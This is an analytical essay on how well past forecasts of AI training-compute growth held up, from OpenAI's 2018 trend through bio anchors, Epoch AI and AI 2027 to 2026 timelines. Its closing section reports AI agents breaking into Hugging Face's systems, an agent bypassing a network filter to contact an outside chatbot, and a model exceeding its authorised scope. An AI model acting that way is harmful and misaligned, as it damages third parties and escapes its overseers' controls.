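OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems. The compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year.

OpenAI gave two main reasons why the trend might continue. Many startups were designing AI chips, and some promised much better energy efficiency within one or two years. The hardware for the largest training runs also cost less than $10 million, so companies could afford far more. OpenAI cautiously concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term.

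The trend stopped almost at once. Training AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), and AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 in 2020. The record had roughly doubled in two and a half years, whereas the trend implied nine doublings. A blog post from that time, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, rather than the roughly ten the trend implied.

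Growth later resumed at a slower pace. From AlexNet to Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute grew about a billionfold, or fivefold a year, doubling every five months. OpenAI had found a real long-run trend, but its data ended at an unusually high point. Because the small difference between doubling every 3.4 months and every five compounds, extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025 gives a training run 50,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

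Startups did not cause the growth that followed. GPT-3 and Grok 4 both ran on Nvidia's GPUs, and Cerebras, one of the most successful startups, had revenue of only $24.6 million in 2022. Competition from startups may have pushed Nvidia to improve its chips faster, but nobody can measure that. OpenAI had attributed the earlier growth mainly to researchers who used more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. This explanation fits the later growth too.

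Some early readers drew pessimistic conclusions from OpenAI's figures for compute growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined how long experiments could keep growing at that rate. *On AI and Compute* summarises Ben Garfinkel's argument that if recent progress had needed such huge increases in compute, people should expect less from each further increase. Compute later grew more slowly, but AI progress did not slow with it.

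### The bill that never came

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is the best-known prediction of a slowdown. Lohn and Musser calculated what OpenAI's trend would cost if it continued. At Google's cloud prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. The largest training run would therefore cost $450 million at the end of 2021. It would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than the entire output of the US economy by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027, because the cost would still double every four months.

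They also expected chips to run out. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million accelerators a year, and that a single training run that kept to the trend would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years at the end of 2025. A third limit was the traffic between chips, which some experts thought would prevent much larger clusters.

Lohn and Musser predicted that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. They were right, though by their arithmetic any other result was unlikely. They were wrong to expect that progress would then come much more from better algorithms and specialised applications than from massive increases in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

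The old trend line implied that a model would be trained with just over a million petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the end of 2021. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Developers therefore reached that scale about three years late.

The limits Lohn and Musser named do not explain the delay very well. Growth had already stalled between 2018 and 2020, when the largest runs cost a few million dollars and needed a tiny share of the world's chips. Networking didn't prevent larger clusters either. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest language models of 2021, used 4,480 GPUs, and by early 2025 Colossus 1 had about 200,000.

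Computing also became much cheaper. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, training Grok 4 would have cost $2.6 billion, compared with roughly $450 million at hardware prices. The first figure uses a cloud price and the second covers only hardware, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training runs in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. That is well below the $3.5 billion that the trend line implied by October 2022.

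### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, based on comparisons with quantities such as the computing done by a human brain. She then forecast how quickly that amount would become affordable. Her median was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

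The second step had three inputs. The table compares her central assumptions with the growth since then.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.3× to 1.5× a year |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4× a year | About $450 million in 2025; recent growth 3.5× a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× to 1.4× a year | 2.1× to 3.5× a year in most estimates |

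Her assumption about computing per dollar was good. Her spending figure for 2025 was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. She expected spending growth to slow sharply after that, but there was little sign of a slowdown in 2026. The biggest error so far is in her estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an analysis that also concluded that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

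An error of this kind moves the forecast by many years. At Cotra's long-run rates, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a millionfold increase takes 15 years. If training compute instead grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, it takes six years.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on these inputs. The requirement was also far more uncertain, since her estimates of it ranged over more than 20 orders of magnitude. Better hardware forecasts would have brought her dates forward, but they wouldn't have resolved how much compute transformative AI needs.

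### What suppliers could deliver by 2030

Later forecasters looked at supply directly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It considered four limits: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and a "latency wall", which arises because each training step has to wait for the one before it, so beyond some point extra chips cannot shorten a run.

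*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* forecast that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's estimated compute, would likely be possible by 2030. If the compute used in the largest runs grew about threefold a year from July 2025, developers would reach that size at the end of 2030. They would reach it in early 2029 with fivefold growth, and in early 2032 with 2.5-fold growth.

The forecast still looks feasible, but the constraints have so far appeared in a different order. The report predicted that electricity would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. In 2026 memory was the scarcest part of the supply chain, although a shortage of buildings and power could still come before 2030.

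A year later, Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth would slow because larger computing clusters take longer to build. A site that needs more than a gigawatt usually takes several years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. One of its examples was Meta's Hyperion data centre, which it expected in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began.

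Construction has gone faster than that example suggested. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and estimates that a gigawatt site usually takes about two years to build. Longer lead times could still slow growth when developers want 10-gigawatt sites, which nobody has built.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again concluded that existing trends could continue to 2030. It named the most credible reasons they might change: investors losing confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI systems taking over much of AI research. The first three would probably slow growth, and the last could speed up progress.

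### The compute forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and become far more capable than people. Its hardware forecast is much more detailed than its predecessors. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted in April 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million at the end of 2027. He got this rate from two parts:

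1.35 (better chips) × 1.65 (more chips) = 2.23

Dean expected memory and advanced packaging, rather than processor wafers, to limit the number of chips. He expected the computing power of the leading AI company, for which he used OpenAI as an example, to grow 3.4-fold a year. This was faster than the total because the company's share of the world's chips would also rise.

| | Dean's forecast or estimate | Later estimate |
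|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 11 million | 13 million |
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| OpenAI at the end of 2024 | 460,000 | 384,000 |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.6 million, at 3.4-fold growth | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI's computing costs in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| OpenAI's computing costs in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned |
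| Largest training run by mid-2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

These are very good forecasts, though most of them looked less than a year ahead, when suppliers had already taken many of the orders. Dean expected the world stock to double during 2025. According to Epoch AI, it tripled, but from a lower starting level than he thought. He also put China's use of the world's AI computing power at around 13 per cent. Epoch AI finds that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

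Dean was less accurate about how a developer uses its chips. He thought that training runs took 40 per cent of OpenAI's computing in 2024 and research experiments only 4 per cent. Josh You estimates that final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and that experiments took most of the rest. The categories don't match exactly, since Dean counted generating synthetic training data separately, but his 4 per cent for experiments was almost certainly too low.

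Accurate hardware numbers are little evidence that the rest of *AI 2027* is right. Dean calls his estimates of chip production informed, but he calls his estimates of how companies would use the chips in 2027 exploratory. A reader could accept the estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents and still doubt that they would lead to superhuman researchers.

### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's 50 per cent time horizon. Their model begins with two equations:

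Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. A larger λ means experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find as algorithms get better.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Suppose also that training and experiments take constant shares of the developer's research compute, which grows at rate g. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

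ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, so ε must have been roughly constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

To test this, they compared large and small models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic chart, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude. They estimated ε at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks rather than measuring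 them directly, and two families are a small sample.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, which implied slower growth from about 2028. The model projected a one-month time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

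When Whitfill and colleagues included a growing number of human researchers, halving the growth rate of compute reduced the horizon's growth rate by about 45 per cent instead of 50. When they assumed that extra compute becomes less useful at larger scales, as the data weakly suggested, a one-week horizon came seven years late instead of two. But the model excludes AI systems that could improve algorithms without more compute for experiments. If such systems are possible, the delays could be much shorter.

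*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, made a similar but vaguer prediction that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. It also included a simple extrapolation from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. If horizons doubled every 218 days, they would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029.

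Progress has been much faster than that. About 15 months after o1, the extrapolation gives a horizon of just under three hours. METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though on a revised set of tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires only 3.4 doublings. That would take just over a year at one doubling every four months, two years at the older rate of one every seven months, and four years at half the older rate. The dates Whitfill and colleagues gave are therefore probably too late. Horizons have also grown faster than compute since 2024, which a fixed ratio between the two cannot explain.

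### Three rates of growth

Suppose a frontier developer's compute grows by a factor of 4, 2.5 or 1.5 a year for three years. Fourfold growth would roughly continue what OpenAI and its competitors achieved in 2025. They could expect 2.5-fold growth if they kept a constant share of the world's stock of compute and that stock kept growing at its recent rate. Growth would be about 1.5-fold after a few years of flat spending on chips.

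The effect on capability depends on whether algorithmic progress needs compute. The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year when compute grows fourfold. In the columns headed "regardless", it triples every year however fast compute grows. In the columns headed "with compute", its growth rate falls in proportion to the growth rate of compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The last two columns use Whitfill and colleagues' value for ε.

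| Yearly growth of compute | Compute after three years | Effective compute, regardless | Effective compute, with compute | Time horizon, regardless | Time horizon, with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 64× | 1,730× | 1,730× | 30× | 30× |
| 2.5× | 16× | 420× | 140× | 16× | 9× |
| 1.5× | 3.4× | 91× | 9× | 8× | 2.7× |

A thirtyfold increase from 16 hours would take the horizon to nearly three working months. With the slowest compute growth, the horizon would reach about three weeks if algorithms kept improving regardless, and about one week if they did not.

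Results on the Epoch Capabilities Index are similar. If the index rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), the fastest growth adds 48 points in three years. The slowest adds 29 points if algorithms keep improving and 14 if that improvement slows. At its recent pace, the index would rise about 42 points in three years, so the two slowest-growth results are about two-thirds and one-third of that pace, respectively.

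Developers' behavior suggests that improving algorithms does take compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You says that AI companies are using a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. The same article cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers such experiments essential before a long and costly training run. This shows that experiments are useful at current prices, but not how much progress would slow with fewer of them.

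The "with compute" columns are probably too pessimistic for a period as short as three years, because they are based on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. A developer whose compute grows only 1.5-fold a year still has all its old chips for experiments, and the shortage of new ones takes time to have its full effect. AI systems that help with research could also keep algorithms improving for longer. OpenAI's researchers seem to expect such help, since their spending on coding agents has recently doubled about once a month, according to Epoch AI.

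### Timelines published in 2026

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, still expects rapid progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. In the group's scenario, hardware matters most as a limit on experiments. Dean projects that the share of the leading company's compute used for experiments will rise to 35 per cent in late 2027. By then AI systems do most of the research work, so the company has plenty of researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

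The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts ("superforecasters"), reports much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

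These dates are personal judgements, not outputs of a hardware model, so each panellist can decide how much weight to give chips. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament did include questions about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, the same three inputs Cotra used. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

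Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forecasts like this depend heavily on hardware because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning now takes far more compute. The rapid progress of 2026 does not contradict Ord's forecast, since he expects the slowdown not to begin until 2027 or later.

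### Does a mature market speed up progress or slow it down?

Some people who think AI chips have become an ordinary commercial product expect progress to speed up, because a proven market attracts investment and competition makes chips better and cheaper. Others expect it to slow down, because products usually mature after their makers have used up the easy improvements.

The hyperscalers' investment has grown, and analysts expect another large increase in 2027. But Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, these companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, unless their income catches up.

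The history of computing also makes it doubtful that a mature chip market attracts the money. OpenAI's analysis found that the compute used to train AI systems doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, even though companies and researchers could buy commercial processors for most of that period. Growth sped up only when neural networks gave people a reason to buy many more chips for a single training run.

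Competition has given buyers more chips to choose from, but it has had less effect on prices. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, and its nearest rivals' margins are about 55 per cent. If competition cut Nvidia's margin to 55 per cent, its customers would get 1.8 times as many chips for the same money. That would be a large gain, but it could happen only once, and not while memory and TSMC's factories are fully booked, since lower prices wouldn't create more chips.

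Some gains, such as those from lower precision, are nearly used up, which supports part of the argument for a slowdown. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. All else equal, growth would then fall from fivefold a year to about threefold. Developers could respond by using more chips at once, which would mean spending more.

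However, similar signs that gains were running out have misled people before. In 2022 Lohn and Musser noted that the price of computing had not fallen since 2017. At Google's rental prices, Nvidia's A100 offered only 5 per cent more 32-bit performance per dollar than the V100. They also thought that savings from lower precision were quickly reaching practical limits. Performance per dollar has since grown quickly, partly through lower-precision 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

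The argument about investment concerns how much developers can spend, while the one about exhausted gains concerns how much compute each dollar buys and how long a training run can last. Higher spending has contributed more to the growth of compute in recent years than cheaper chips have, so for the next few years spending growth matters more than whether chip designers run out of ideas. If spending levels off, better chips become the main source of growth, and a lack of new ideas matters much more.

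### Pauses for safety

In 2026 developers also paused some training for reasons unrelated to chips or money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

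OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

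Short pauses have little effect on the long-run growth of compute. A developer that stopped training for a quarter of every year would do 25 per cent less training. If its computing power grew fourfold a year, it would make up that difference in about two and a half months. During the pauses, it could still use its chips for other work, such as serving older models to customers.

During an indefinite pause, by contrast, new chips add nothing to the training of the most capable models. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and a larger supply of accelerators does not make that happen sooner.
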